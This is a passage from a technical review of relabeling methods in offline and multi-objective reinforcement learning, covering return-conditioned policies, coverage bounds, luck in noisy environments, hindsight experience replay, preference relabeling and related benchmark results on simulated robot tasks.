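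Coverage here requires the return to match the target exactly, which is a problem when rewards are continuous. The probability that a running robot earns a return of exactly 80 is zero, so $\alpha$ is zero and the bound is infinite. Wachi and colleagues make this criticism of the single-return theorem, and their version, described below, replaces the probability with a density.

#### Relabeled copies do not raise coverage

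$\alpha$ is the probability that the behavior policy achieves the pair, so adding trajectories with new labels does not change it.

Counting labels instead can give a false bound, as the dataset with missing combinations shows. After relabeling, a quarter of the examples carried the label (80, 2). Setting $\alpha$ to 0.25 gives a factor of 6, and since the environment is deterministic, the bound on the error would be zero. But the policy earned 20 when asked for 80. The proof fails for these examples because it relies on the label being the trajectory's actual outcome. The true $\alpha$ was zero, so the theorem gave no bound.

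#### The inequality for cost

The theorem includes a second inequality for cost. As printed, it is

$$z_C - J_C \;\leq\; K\,\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2,$$

with the cost target $z_C$ first and the achieved cost $J_C$ subtracted from it. This limits how far the achieved cost can fall *below* the target. A user who sets a cost limit needs the opposite guarantee, that the cost won't go far above it, and the inequality as printed allows any amount of overshoot.

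The appendix doesn't resolve this. It proves the reward case in full and then states that the cost case "proceeds analogously". The discussion after the theorem treats the result as a limit on the mismatch in either direction, which is probably right. The key steps in the reward proof bound the absolute difference, so they should also limit overshoot if costs are scaled to at most 1 per step. But Bai and colleagues do not state that version, and the printed inequality can't be cited as a safety guarantee. Even the repaired version would cover only the average cost, which can stay within the limit while a few episodes far exceed it.

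### Joinable targets with almost no coverage

A target can have tiny coverage even when every step needed to reach it appears many times in the data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a deterministic example in which the first action leads to one of two branches. In the good branch, the right action earns 1 per step, but the behavior policy takes it only 10 percent of the time. In the poor branch, the right action earns 0.5 per step, and the policy takes it half the time.

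Reaching a total of $k$ therefore requires $k$ right actions in the good branch, with a probability proportional to $0.1^k$. The poor branch requires $2k$ right actions, but they are more common there, so the probability is proportional to $0.25^k$. Most recordings that reached a modest total went through the poor branch, so a policy asked for that total goes there too. Only a total above $H/2$ identifies the good branch, because the poor branch can't yield that much. The chance of recording such a total is at most $10^{-H/2}$, or one in ten billion for an episode of 20 steps.

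A method based on *dynamic programming*, which computes each state's value from the values of the states that follow it, only needs each individual step to appear somewhere in the data, so it can find the good branch from an ordinary amount of data. Return conditioning cannot reach the target in practice, even though the target is joinable and the environment has no noise.

Even in deterministic environments, low coverage also hurts because it leaves too little data to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the gap between the ideal policy and one trained on a finite dataset, and this bound is also proportional to $1/\alpha$. The part of the bound that depends on the amount of data shrinks only with the fourth root of that amount, so halving that part takes sixteen times as much data.

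### Luck

In a noisy environment, a recorded target may not be achievable. Suppose an episode consists of one choice between two actions. The risky action always gives a reward of 10, with a cost of 0 one time in ten and 10 otherwise. The safe action gives a reward of 4 and a cost of 0. The behavior policy takes each action half the time.

A user asks for (10, 0). The safe action never produces this pair, and the risky action produces it 10 percent of the time, so it occurs in 5 percent of the recordings. The formula gives

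$$\pi(\text{risky} \mid 10, 0) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.05} = 1.$$

When the user asks for zero cost, the policy takes the risky action every time, at an average cost of 9. It is the most dangerous policy available.

No policy can do what the user asked. A policy that takes the risky action with probability $p$ has an average reward of $4 + 6p$ and an average cost of $9p$. A cost of zero requires $p = 0$, which yields a reward of 4. Yet the dataset's Pareto frontier contains only (10, 0), because that outcome beats both (4, 0) and (10, 10). Anyone who relies on this frontier will conclude that the safe action is a poor choice. This is why methods that copy behavior from the best safe trajectories need to filter out lucky ones.

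The printed inequality for cost is also unhelpful in this case. The target is 0 and the achieved cost is 9, so the left-hand side is −9 and the inequality holds trivially. The two-sided version would also hold, but it would not be very informative, because its bound is larger than the largest possible overshoot. With costs divided by 10 to fit the scale, the overshoot is 0.9, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.05, which makes the bound 2.2.

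A target of (4, 0) would have solved the problem here, since only the safe action leads to that pair. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that a better target is not always available. In one of their examples, with the noise set to 0.1, the good action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.9 and the bad action does so with probability 0.1; otherwise the return is 0. The behavior policy takes the good action only 10 percent of the time, so successes with the good action and successes with the bad action each make up 9 percent of all recordings. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 therefore takes each action half the time and averages 0.5, while always taking the good action would average 0.9. The only other return in the data is 0, and conditioning on that gives a worse average.

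#### Labels without the luck

*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) demonstrates the problem in a gambling task and in the board game Connect Four. The gambling task has one action with a sure reward of 1 and two gambles that can win or lose. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it occasionally fails to block the rightmost column. The agent moves first, so it can force a win by playing well to the end. It can also try to stack four pieces in the rightmost column, which works only if the opponent fails to block. Both kinds of win are labeled "win" in the recordings, so a policy that conditions on winning cannot distinguish a forced win from a lucky one.

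ESPER, the proposed remedy, groups trajectories so that the grouping carries no information about chance events. It then labels each trajectory with its group's average return and conditions on that label. The same idea applied to reward and cost would label every risky trajectory in the example (10, 9) and every safe one (4, 0). The label (10, 0) would disappear from the training set, and the remaining labels would describe what the user will get on average. This is also relabeling, but its purpose is to make labels more accurate rather than to make them vary independently.

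*Dichotomy of Control* (2022) has the same aim. It conditions the policy on a learned summary of the future, and training removes information about the environment's randomness from that summary so that the policy tries to control only its own actions. In theory, the resulting policies are *consistent*, meaning they achieve the return they are conditioned on. The method outperformed ordinary return conditioning in highly random environments, but the paper acknowledges that it still falls short at stitching.

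Both remedies address the theorem's $\varepsilon$ but not its $\alpha$. They can stop a policy from aiming for a (10, 0) that was achieved by luck, but they can't add an example of (80, 2) to a dataset that has none.

### Improvement, but at what?

Russo proves that success conditioning, meaning imitation of the actions in successful trajectories, never lowers the probability of success. This seems to contradict the risky example. He shows that success conditioning exactly solves a *trust-region* problem, which is to improve a policy as much as possible (to a first approximation) without moving it too far from the old one. Chi-squared divergence measures the distance, and the data determine its limit, which is the average action-influence. This is why he describes success conditioning as conservative.

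The example is consistent with this if "success" means achieving exactly (10, 0). The behavior policy then succeeds 5 percent of the time and the conditioned policy 10 percent, a relative improvement of 100 percent, as expected from an action-influence of 1. But the average cost also doubles, from 4.5 to 9. The guarantee covers only the probability of the requested outcome, while the user also cares about what happens in the other 90 percent of episodes.

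Russo also notes that trajectories succeed partly because of their actions and partly because of favorable draws from the environment, and that a policy that imitates them "cannot re-create the luck". In a noisy environment, the trained policy may therefore seldom reach the states that appear in successful trajectories. His bound on the effect of training error includes a factor for this mismatch, the largest ratio between how often successful trajectories visit a state and how often the trained policy does. In a deterministic environment the factor is 1, so a good fit to the trajectories carries over directly to performance.

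For tasks with a numerical return, he describes a label that avoids the problem. He scales the return to lie between 0 and 1, then randomly marks each trajectory as a success with a probability equal to its scaled return. A trajectory with a scaled return of 0.9, for example, has a 90% chance of counting as a success. Raising the success rate is then the same as raising the average return, so the guarantee applies to the quantity the user wants.

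In practice people use a threshold and call a trajectory successful if its return exceeds some number. Russo shows that raising the threshold can help a great deal up to a point and then do harm. His example has 100 slot machines. One pays 0.9 on average and rarely strays far from that. The other 99 pay 0.5 on average, but their payouts cluster near 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.8, the good machine succeeds 92 percent of the time and a typical volatile one 30 percent, so the label clearly favors the good machine. With a threshold of 0.99, the good machine succeeds only 1.5 percent of the time and the volatile one 6.4 percent, so the label favors the worse machine. (These percentages follow from his payout distributions, taking the middle of the range for the volatile machines.)

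His general formula gives the gain from any such substitute label relative to the gain from the lottery label. This relative gain depends on how strongly the choice of action affects the substitute label and how well the actions that earn this label match the actions that serve the real objective. The match is a correlation, and it can be negative. In the risky example, the action that sometimes produces (10, 0) also has the high average cost. If the aim is low cost, the correlation is −1, and a label with a stronger effect on the policy makes the result worse.

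### Choosing targets that the policy can reach

One can also keep the original labels and choose the requested targets more carefully. This excludes, at least at first, combinations of returns that don't appear in the data, but the remaining targets are more likely to be achievable.

#### Predicting the target from the preference

Zhu and colleagues set return targets for their PEDA agents by fitting a linear regression that predicts the return on each objective from the preference vector. A user who puts more weight on running gets a higher running target and a lower jumping target. The usual practice with a single objective is to ask for the maximum return, but when several objectives compete, asking for the maximum of each produces a set of targets that no training example resembles and no policy could reach.

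With two objectives, the user can then, by design, only choose a point along an approximation of the frontier, so setting one target determines the other. Many users will not mind, since most of the combinations they lose are worse than some point on the frontier.

A straight line is a crude model of a frontier, though. In an invented example, the best returns are (0, 100), (71, 71) and (100, 0) for running weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. A line fitted to these points predicts (57, 57) for a running weight of 0.5, which is less than the robot can achieve. It predicts (107, 7) for a running weight of 1, which is too high for both objectives. Zhu and colleagues mention that other regression or clustering methods could also work.

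Zhu and colleagues also fit the regression only on the expert datasets, because fitting it to weaker data tends to produce targets that are too low. An agent trained on amateur data therefore received targets based on trajectories that were not in its own dataset. For someone who has only amateur data, they suggest fitting the regression to the best trajectories for each preference instead, and they report similar results. In a noisy environment, those targets would again partly reflect luck, because the best trajectories are partly the luckiest ones.

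Zhu and colleagues plot the requested return against the achieved return on the expert data to show that their agents follow their targets. One of the agents stays close to the ideal line within the range of the data and, they report, beyond it. However, the plots combine the objectives into one weighted number, so an agent that delivered too much speed and too little energy saving could still land on the line. The plots are therefore weak evidence that the agents can control each objective.

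#### Testing targets after training

Wachi and colleagues plotted requested cost against actual cost and found that the two often differ, so they choose targets by trying them out. Their method, Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS), keeps the trained Constrained Decision Transformer fixed and searches for the best pair of reward and cost targets to give it.

They explain the gaps between requested and achieved returns with a theorem of their own. For a policy trained on $n$ trajectories and given the target pair $z$, the achieved pair is approximately

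$$J(z) \;\approx\; z + \frac{H^2}{\sqrt{n}}\,\mathcal{F}(z),$$

up to a small bias. $\mathcal{F}$ is a random function that depends on which trajectories happened to be in the dataset. Four times as many trajectories would halve its contribution. Unlike the inequality for cost in Bai and colleagues' theorem, this result covers errors in both directions. It still requires near-deterministic dynamics and some coverage of the requested pair, so it does not extend to combinations that the behavior policy never produces.

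Under suitable conditions $\mathcal{F}$ is smooth, which means that nearby targets have similar errors. A few trials can then predict the results of many untried targets. PLS makes these predictions with *Gaussian processes*, statistical models that give an estimate and a margin of error for each untried point. The search runs as follows:

1. Start from a pair of targets already known to be safe, such as very low ones.
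2. Run the policy with these targets and measure the average reward and cost.
3. Update one model for reward and another for cost.
4. Consider only pairs whose predicted cost stays under the limit even at the pessimistic end of the margin of error. At first, test uncertain pairs that could enlarge this safe set. Later, test the pairs with the highest optimistic estimate of reward.

If the models' assumptions hold, every trial keeps the average cost within the limit with a probability that the user sets. Wachi and colleagues admit that building an accurate model is not always feasible and that a few unsafe runs may occur.

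They compared PLS with the same type of network given the usual targets, which are the highest return in the dataset and the cost limit itself. Both setups use the same network settings, so differences in the results should come from the targets. The table shows four of the nine tasks, with a cost limit of 20. Rewards are scaled to the range in the dataset, and costs are divided by the limit, so a cost above 1 is a violation.

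| Task | Reward, usual targets | Cost, usual targets | Reward, PLS | Cost, PLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Circle | 0.47 | 2.23 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.60 | 1.12 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Hopper-Velocity | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Walker2d-Velocity | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.00 |

On Ant-Circle, better targets brought a policy's cost from more than twice the limit to within it, with a modest loss of reward. On Hopper-Velocity, the usual targets had left most of the cost allowance unused, and PLS used some of it to earn more reward. PLS was the only one of seven methods to stay within the limit on all nine tasks, and on seven of them it earned the most reward of any method that did.

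PLS needs trial runs in the real environment, which offline reinforcement learning is supposed to avoid. It needs far fewer than training a policy from scratch would, since it searches over just two numbers. But those two numbers only select among behaviors that the trained network already has. Wachi and colleagues point out that near-optimal targets do not make the policy near-optimal, so if the search never finds a pair of targets that yields (80, 2), another policy might still reach it.

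## When a new label is true of old behavior

A new label on an old trajectory is a claim about that trajectory, and some claims are easy to check. The recording of a robot's run shows whether it ended at the loading dock, and we can calculate how much the run earned under a nine-to-one preference for speed. But the recording of a single run doesn't show whether a robot *should* move that way under that preference, because that depends on what the alternatives would have earned. Relabeling is safe when the learning algorithm relies only on claims that the recording supports.

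### Goals reached by accident

The best-known form of relabeling comes from tasks with a goal, such as pushing a box to a set spot on a table. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wanted a robot arm to learn such tasks from a reward of −1 at every step until the box is in place. An untrained arm almost never gets the box there, so nearly every recording has the same reward at every step and offers little to learn from.

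"Hindsight Experience Replay" (HER) illustrates the problem with a task in which the agent must turn a random starting string of bits into a random target string, flipping one bit per action. With 40 bits there are about a trillion strings, so an agent that explores at random will in practice never reach the target or receive a reward other than −1. HER replays each failed episode as if the string it ended with had been the target, so the episode now contains a success. A standard value-learning algorithm solved the task for up to 13 bits without HER and up to 50 with it.

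The new label is true by construction. Each goal $g$ comes with a test $f_g(s)$, which equals 1 if state $s$ satisfies the goal. HER needs a rule $m$ that turns any state into a goal which that state satisfies:

$$f_{m(s)}(s) = 1 \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

Such rules are usually trivial. If a goal is a position for the box, $m$ reads off where the box is now.

HER can replay an episode with any goal, reached or not, because the goal affects the agent's actions but not how the environment responds to them. The recorded next state would therefore have followed the same action under any other goal. The algorithm must be off-policy, meaning it can learn about one policy from actions that another policy chose. If the episode never reached the new goal, the recomputed reward is correctly −1 at every step.

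*Hindsight Goal Ranking on Replay Buffer for Sparse Reward Environment* (2021) describes four ways of picking the new goal: the episode's final state, a state from later in the episode, any state from the episode, or any state from the whole store of recordings. The last option often produces goals that the episode never reached. All four give correct rewards, but Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) report in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that goals from the episode's near future worked best in the original experiments.

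Relabeling is more restricted for a policy trained by imitation. The policy copies the recorded actions, so the trajectory must at least have reached the goal on its label. Even then, the policy may learn poor behavior. If a robot wandered around the warehouse before reaching the dock, a policy that imitates the run will wander too. A critic trained with a reward of −1 per step can learn that a more direct route is better, provided the data contain the segments of that route.

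### One transition under three preferences

Bonin and colleagues point out that HER's argument does not carry over to preferences. Any state the agent reached can serve as a goal in HER, because success means being close to whichever goal the programmer supplies. A nine-to-one preference for speed cannot be relabeled on the same grounds, because a preference is not a state that an agent can reach.

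Critics can still use relabeled preferences if the recording contains the full reward vector $r$. For any preference $\omega$, the weighted reward $\omega \cdot r$ is exactly what the agent would have received under that preference.

Take an invented transition. A walking robot pushes off hard and receives a reward of 4 for speed and 1 for saving energy. In the next state it can push again or glide. Suppose the critic currently estimates that pushing there leads to a total of (40, 10) and gliding to (20, 35), whatever the preference. It learns by moving its estimate for the recorded action toward the target value

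$$y(\omega) = \omega \cdot r + \gamma \max_{a'} \, \omega \cdot Q(s', a', \omega),$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $Q$ is the critic's estimate of the return vector, and the discount factor $\gamma$, here 0.9, makes later rewards count slightly less. For comparison, suppose that another recording shows the robot gliding in the original state, with a reward of (2, 4) and the same next state.

| Preference (speed, energy) | Weighted reward for pushing | Better next action | Target value for pushing | Target value for gliding |
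|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 3.7 | push | 37.0 | 35.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | glide | 27.25 | 27.75 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 1.3 | glide | 31.45 | 33.95 |

One transition has produced three correct training examples about pushing, one for each preference. A policy trained against this critic pushes under the first preference and glides under the other two, even if the robot was set to save energy when the push was recorded.

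But only the weighted reward is exact. The rest of the target value is an estimate of what happens after the next state, and it may depend on actions the robot never took in that state. An agent that can still practice will eventually try those actions and correct the estimate, but the error can remain if the dataset is fixed.

Recomputing rewards step by step also works only if the user's preference is a weighted sum of the returns. Suppose the user's score is the smaller of the two returns, and the robot earns rewards of (4, 0) and then (0, 4). The returns are (4, 4), so the score is 4, but taking the smaller reward at each step and adding them up gives 0. A limit on total cost causes the same problem, because the cost of a single step doesn't determine whether the episode exceeds the limit.

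The recomputed reward makes no difference to an imitating policy, because the policy's training error doesn't include the reward. If the programmer attaches (0.1, 0.9) to the push, the policy learns to push when the user wants to save energy. The 1.3 in the table is correct, but training never compares it with the 3.8 that gliding would have earned.

### Preferences drawn at random

*A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) introduced envelope Q-learning, which makes full use of this freedom. The agent draws a preference for each episode and acts on it, but stores only the state, action, reward vector and next state. To train the critic, the algorithm draws a batch of stored transitions and a separate batch of preferences, and computes a target value for every pairing. A batch of 32 transitions and 8 preferences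 would give 256 training examples.

The "envelope" is a change to the maximum in the formula above. The algorithm looks for the best next action under the current preference $\omega$, and also considers the critic's estimates for the other preferences $\omega'$ in the batch:

$$y(\omega) = r + \gamma \, Q(s', a^*, \omega^*), \qquad (a^*, \omega^*) = \arg\max_{a',\, \omega'} \, \omega \cdot Q(s', a', \omega').$$

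Here $y$ is a vector with one target value per objective. Suppose the critic's best estimate for an even preference is (25, 20), which scores 22.5 under that preference. Its estimates for a preference with slightly more weight on speed include (30, 22), which scores 26 under the even preference, so the envelope uses that estimate instead. Behavior that the agent discovered under one preference thus improves the estimates for others.

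The experiments don't show how much of the benefit comes from relabeling. In a test where an agent searches a tree for fruit with six nutrients, envelope Q-learning scored 0.987 out of 1 for finding the optimal outcomes, while an earlier algorithm without the envelope scored 0.914, but both used hindsight replay. More direct evidence is that both algorithms found more of the optimal outcomes, and came closer to the best achievable result for each preference, when each batch included more preferences.

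In a restaurant-booking dialogue task, the success rate rose as the user put more weight on success over brevity. The preference therefore influenced behavior, but the user could still set only one trade-off.

Random preferences can also correct an imbalance in the labels, which is why *PD-MORL* (Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras, 2022) uses them. Its agent draws a preference uniformly for each episode, but some preferences lead to longer episodes and so appear on more of the stored transitions. For example, a robot that saves energy moves slowly and falls less often, so its episodes last longer. To correct for this, PD-MORL stores each transition with several additional random preferences.

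Suppose that half the episodes are run with a preference for speed and last 100 steps, and the other half are run with a preference for saving energy and last 400. Then 80 percent of the stored transitions carry an energy-saving preference. If the programmer adds three random preferences to each original one, that share falls to 57.5 percent. But 80 percent of the recorded behavior still comes from slow runs, so the critic trains on a more even spread of preferences and no more fast running than before. Basaklar and colleagues deal with the behavior separately by having parallel processes collect new episodes, each for its own part of the range of preferences, which isn't possible with a fixed dataset.

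PD-MORL also changes what a preference means. A weighted sum can favor whichever objective has the larger scale. In the paper's example, the preference is (0.9, 0.1) and two actions have returns of (0.9, 1) and (0.1, 10). The second action scores higher, 1.09 to 0.91, although the user put nine times as much weight on the first objective. To prevent this, Basaklar and colleagues multiply the weighted sum by the cosine of the angle between the preference and the estimated return vector. The first action then scores 0.68 and the second 0.13.

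This makes the preference partly a request for a ratio of returns, so behavior depends more on the preference. It also loses some of the precision of the original argument. A user who actually values the objectives at nine to one, in their recorded units, is better off with the action worth 1.09. Rescaling the rewards would address the difference in units without changing the rule.

The best outcome for a preference may not lie in the same direction as the preference. To allow for this, Basaklar and colleagues first train the agent on a few fixed preferences and use the results to adjust the angles. This went wrong on MO-Hopper, where the even preference produced returns of (1227, 1310), worse on both objectives than the (1778, 4971) from a preference for the first objective alone. PD-MORL's hypervolume there was 18.8 million, against 20.2 million for an earlier method that trains a separate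 network for each trade-off. PD-MORL beat that method on the other four robot tasks, but the comparison tests the whole design, not the relabeling alone.

In both algorithms, the random draws make preference and behavior less dependent on each other. This would make an imitator fail, as the earlier lottery example showed. These algorithms can still work because the critic receives the reward vector and can learn which actions serve which preference.

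### Labels chosen to fit the trajectory

To relabel a trajectory, a programmer can look for the task it serves best instead of trying random ones. *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pinto and Abbeel, 2020) uses this approach to extend HER to tasks with arbitrary reward functions, including weighted preferences.

Labeling each trajectory with the task under which it earned the most reward fails when tasks have different reward scales. Suppose three trajectories earn (900, 10), (600, 30) and (300, 50) for speed and energy saving, and the only candidate tasks are pure speed and pure energy saving. All three get the speed label, including the slowest, because speed rewards are larger numbers.

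Li and colleagues compare each trajectory with other trajectories instead:

1. Draw a set of candidate tasks at random.
2. Compute the trajectory's return under each one.
3. For each task, find the share of recent trajectories that did no better.
4. Choose the task or tasks with the highest share.

In the example, the first run ranks highest for speed and the third for energy saving, so they are labeled with those tasks. The second run ties, ranking second on both. Li and colleagues break ties by how far the run's return on each task exceeds the critic's estimate of what the current policy would earn on it. A faster version skips the ranking and uses only this difference. They report that the ranking method reached better final performance than their baselines with as little as 20 percent of the practice.

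Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, derive a similar rule from theory. *Inverse* reinforcement learning starts from behavior and infers which reward the agent was trying to earn. They show that the best way to relabel a trajectory $\tau$ is to draw its task $\psi$ with probability

$$q(\psi \mid \tau) \propto p(\psi)\, \exp\big(R_\psi(\tau) - \log Z(\psi)\big),$$

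where $p(\psi)$ is how common the task is and $R_\psi(\tau)$ is the trajectory's return under it. The term $\log Z(\psi)$ is large for tasks on which high returns are easy to get. Subtracting it does the work of the ranking in Generalized Hindsight.

Suppose trajectory A has a return of 10 under task 1 and 1 under task 2, while trajectory B has returns of 8 and 4. The tasks are equally common, and the programmer estimates each task's $Z$ by averaging $\exp(R_\psi)$ over the two trajectories. Without the correction, B would get task 1 with 98 percent probability. With it, B gets task 2 with 89 percent probability, and A gets task 1 with 95 percent probability.

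HER's simplest version, which uses the final state as the goal, is a special case. Eysenbach and colleagues define a reward of minus infinity for ending anywhere but the goal and 0 otherwise. Every goal except the state actually reached then has a probability of zero. All routes to the goal are equally good under this reward, which makes the reached state a convenient label. They add that this reward is rarely the measure of success people care about.

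Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that the relabeled data are at least as close as the original data to an ideal set in which every trajectory suits its task. This guarantee is relative to the original data, so if every recorded run is clumsy, the least clumsy fast run still gets the speed label. That does little harm in the version of their method that trains a critic, because the critic learns from the low reward. Their other version imitates the relabeled trajectories directly, so its policy would learn to move fast but clumsily.

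Best-fit labels make the preference correlate with the behavior. With 50 slow and 50 fast trajectories, random draws would give each preference an equal mix of both, while best-fit assignment labels all the fast trajectories with a preference for speed and all the slow ones with a preference for saving energy. An imitator needs this correlation so that the label helps predict the action. But it also brings back D4MORL's redundancy between the preference and the returns.

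Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022) avoid judging what a trajectory is good for. Their *Pareto Conditioned Networks* use the achieved return vector itself as the label, much as a Decision Transformer uses a single return. A run that earned 60 for speed and 30 for energy saving carries the label (60, 30), which is true whether or not (60, 30) is a good result. No label could depend more closely on the trajectory, since the trajectory determines it completely. Any correlation between the recorded returns therefore passes unchanged into the labels. (Other methods turn the achieved returns into a preference, or raise the reward target above what the trajectory achieved. Those labels need arguments of their own.)

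### Demonstrations for the wrong preference

Many offline algorithms use a critic and imitation together. A critic alone tends to overrate actions that the data lack, so the designers add a penalty for departing from the recorded action. A typical policy $\pi$ maximizes

$$\omega \cdot Q\big(s, \pi(s, \omega), \omega\big) \;-\; \kappa\, \lVert \pi(s, \omega) - a \rVert^2,$$

where $a$ is the recorded action and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is valid for any preference. The second treats the recorded action as a good example for $\omega$, whatever $\omega$ is.

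Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, call this the *preference-inconsistent demonstration problem*. They trained one policy for each of two opposite preferences on the amateur MO-Ant data. When trained on the whole dataset, the two policies earned nearly the same returns, and both did worse than the policies that had produced the data. Performance improved as Lin and colleagues removed trajectories recorded under preferences far from the target preference.

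A simple case shows why the policies became so alike. Suppose that in some state half the recordings use full throttle, 1.0, and the other half use 0.2. The action with the smallest average squared distance from both is 0.6. If preferences are random, the penalty pulls the policy toward 0.6 under every preference, even though none of the recordings use that throttle.

One remedy is to filter the demonstrations. Lin and colleagues assume that nobody recorded the original preferences, so they estimate each trajectory's preference from its share of return on each objective. They train the policy for $\omega$ only on trajectories whose estimated preference is close to $\omega$, with a threshold that sets how close. At the strictest threshold, they use each trajectory only for its own estimated preference. Loosening the threshold weakens the link between label and behavior, until any trajectory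 can be used for any preference.

The other remedy is to keep all the data but use a more flexible model of the recorded actions. Lin and colleagues tried a *variational autoencoder* and a *diffusion model*, two types of network that can represent several distinct options. Such a model can learn that drivers use either 1.0 or 0.2, and the critic then selects between them.

The table gives hypervolumes in millions at the two ends of the dial.

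| Dataset | Squared error, tied | Squared error, random | Autoencoder, tied | Autoencoder, random | Diffusion, tied | Diffusion, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MO-Ant, amateur | 5.49 | 3.78 | 5.48 | 4.66 | 6.13 | 6.15 |
| MO-HalfCheetah, amateur | 5.75 | 3.54 | 5.74 | 4.54 | 5.69 | 5.72 |
| MO-Ant, expert | 5.75 | 4.16 | 5.70 | 5.47 | 6.15 | 5.80 |
| MO-Hopper, expert | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.4 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 9.6 |

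Tying the preferences to the trajectories helped on all ten datasets with squared error or the autoencoder. With diffusion, this filter made little difference on four of the five amateur datasets, so the flexible model made the filter largely unnecessary there. The filter still helped on expert data, most of all on MO-Hopper. This may be because expert recordings contain less variety at each state, so the critic has less to compare.

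Lin and colleagues also tested a method that uses a pessimistic critic instead of an imitation penalty. The critic lowers its estimates for the policy's own actions relative to the recorded ones. On amateur MO-Ant and MO-Hopper, random preferences did slightly better than tied ones. They reduced hypervolume by about 3 percent on MO-HalfCheetah and 7 percent on MO-Swimmer. With the squared-error penalty, the reduction on MO-HalfCheetah had been 38 percent. These results fit the diagnosis that random preferences do harm mainly through imitation.

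Filtering can't help much if all the data come from one preference. Lin and colleagues built such datasets from older robot recordings whose designers had not tried to collect varied trade-offs. They kept the states and actions and recomputed separate rewards for speed and energy saving. They then trained their own policies with random preferences. On one MO-HalfCheetah dataset, the best recorded trajectories had a hypervolume of 13.2 million. One of Zhu and colleagues' imitation agents, given estimated preferences, reached 11.7 million, and the diffusion policy reached 35.6 million.

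The critic evidently led to behavior that no single recording showed, but a critic was not sufficient by itself, since the pessimistic one reached only 11.9 million on the same data. Lin and colleagues also ran the diffusion policy, but not the others, in the environment for 30 episodes before each test to choose how strongly it should imitate the data. Covering all 101 test preferences this way takes 3,030 episodes, so the result is not purely offline.

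## Using the achieved trade-off as the preference label

A robot that earns 60 for speed and 30 for saving energy gets two thirds of its total from speed. A relabeling program can record that split as the preference (0.67, 0.33) and train on the run as if a user had asked for it. Zhu and colleagues used the same formula to match policies to preferences in D4MORL, but they applied it to the average returns of trained policies, whereas here it applies to single runs, good or bad. Unlike the ranking rule of Li and colleagues, this calculation doesn't compare each run with others, so even a robot that shuffles forward for a second and falls over gets a preference label.

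Two studies of this label reach nearly opposite conclusions. Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2025), in *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, report gains on most of their tasks, while Bonin and colleagues report harm in just over half of theirs. Neither study tests a fixed dataset, because their agents keep collecting data and adding it to the replay buffer, the store of past transitions that the critic learns from. Lin and colleagues come closest to such a test, and the achieved label did well in it.

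### Hindsight Preference Replay

Shianifar and colleagues build on CAPQL, an algorithm whose policy and critic both take the preference as an input. CAPQL trains on each transition only under the preference that the agent was following at the time. Hindsight Preference Replay (HPR) adds copies of the transition with other preferences and leaves the networks and training objectives alone:

1. Draw a preference $\omega$ for the episode, act on it, and store each transition with it.
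2. For each transition, draw up to four more preferences close to $\omega$ and store a copy with each.
3. When the episode ends, turn its discounted return vector $G$ into a preference and store another copy of every transition with that.
4. Train on batches in which relabeled copies make up a chosen share, between 0.3 and 0.7.

Only the third step uses the achieved trade-off. The weights of this "return-aligned" label are proportional to

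$$\text{softplus}(G_i) = \ln\left(1 + e^{G_i}\right),$$

which barely changes large positive returns and turns negative ones into small positive numbers, so that no weight is negative.

The second step draws labels from a *Dirichlet distribution*, a probability distribution over weights that sum to one. The labels average to the original preference, and a parameter $\kappa$ sets how tightly they cluster around it. For an even preference, each weight has a standard deviation of 0.15 at $\kappa = 10$ and 0.07 at $\kappa = 50$, the loosest and tightest settings that Shianifar and colleagues tried. The labels are random, like PD-MORL's preferences, but they stay close to the original.

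Shianifar and colleagues warn that careless relabeling can harm learning when objectives conflict strongly, so they filter the new labels for such tasks. One filter accepts a label only if the cosine of the angle between it and the return vector is at least 0.7 or 0.8. For a run that earned (60, 30), a label of (0.9, 0.1) has a cosine of 0.94 and passes, while (0.1, 0.9) has a cosine of 0.54 and fails. The other filter requires the run to score about as well under the new preference as under the old one. They don't mention that this filter accepts only labels that move weight toward the objective with the larger return. If the same run was recorded under an even preference, its score of 45 rises to 48 under (0.6, 0.4) and falls to 42 under (0.4, 0.6).

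They tested HPR on six two-objective robot tasks, with 300,000 environment steps and five random seeds (repeat runs with different random numbers) per task.

| Task | Expected utility, CAPQL | Expected utility, HPR | Hypervolume (millions), CAPQL | Hypervolume (millions), HPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MO-Hopper | 2371 | 2943 | 4.75 | 7.20 |
| MO-Walker2d | 1056 | 1321 | 1.33 | 2.99 |
| MO-HalfCheetah | 1617 | 1603 | 8.72 | 5.99 |
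| MO-Humanoid | 323 | 1613 | 0.52 | 9.63 |
| MO-Ant | 1823 | 2061 | 3.23 | 4.54 |
| MO-Swimmer | 22.2 | 22.1 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

Hypervolume improved on five tasks and expected utility on four. The hypervolume gains on MO-Humanoid, MO-Walker2d and MO-Ant are statistically significant, while those on MO-Hopper and MO-Swimmer could be due to chance. Hypervolume fell significantly on MO-HalfCheetah, where plain CAPQL got further toward the extreme of one objective. Shianifar and colleagues suggest that aggressive relabeling doesn't suit that task's rewards. HPR also left wider gaps between neighboring outcomes on four tasks. They see this as a trade-off for a broader front and recommend less relabeling near the end of training.

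HPR clearly helped on MO-Humanoid, but the experiment can't show whether using the achieved trade-off as the label caused the improvement. Shianifar and colleagues never tested the return-aligned labels without the Dirichlet ones, and they don't say which settings produced the final results.

### A label that erases costs

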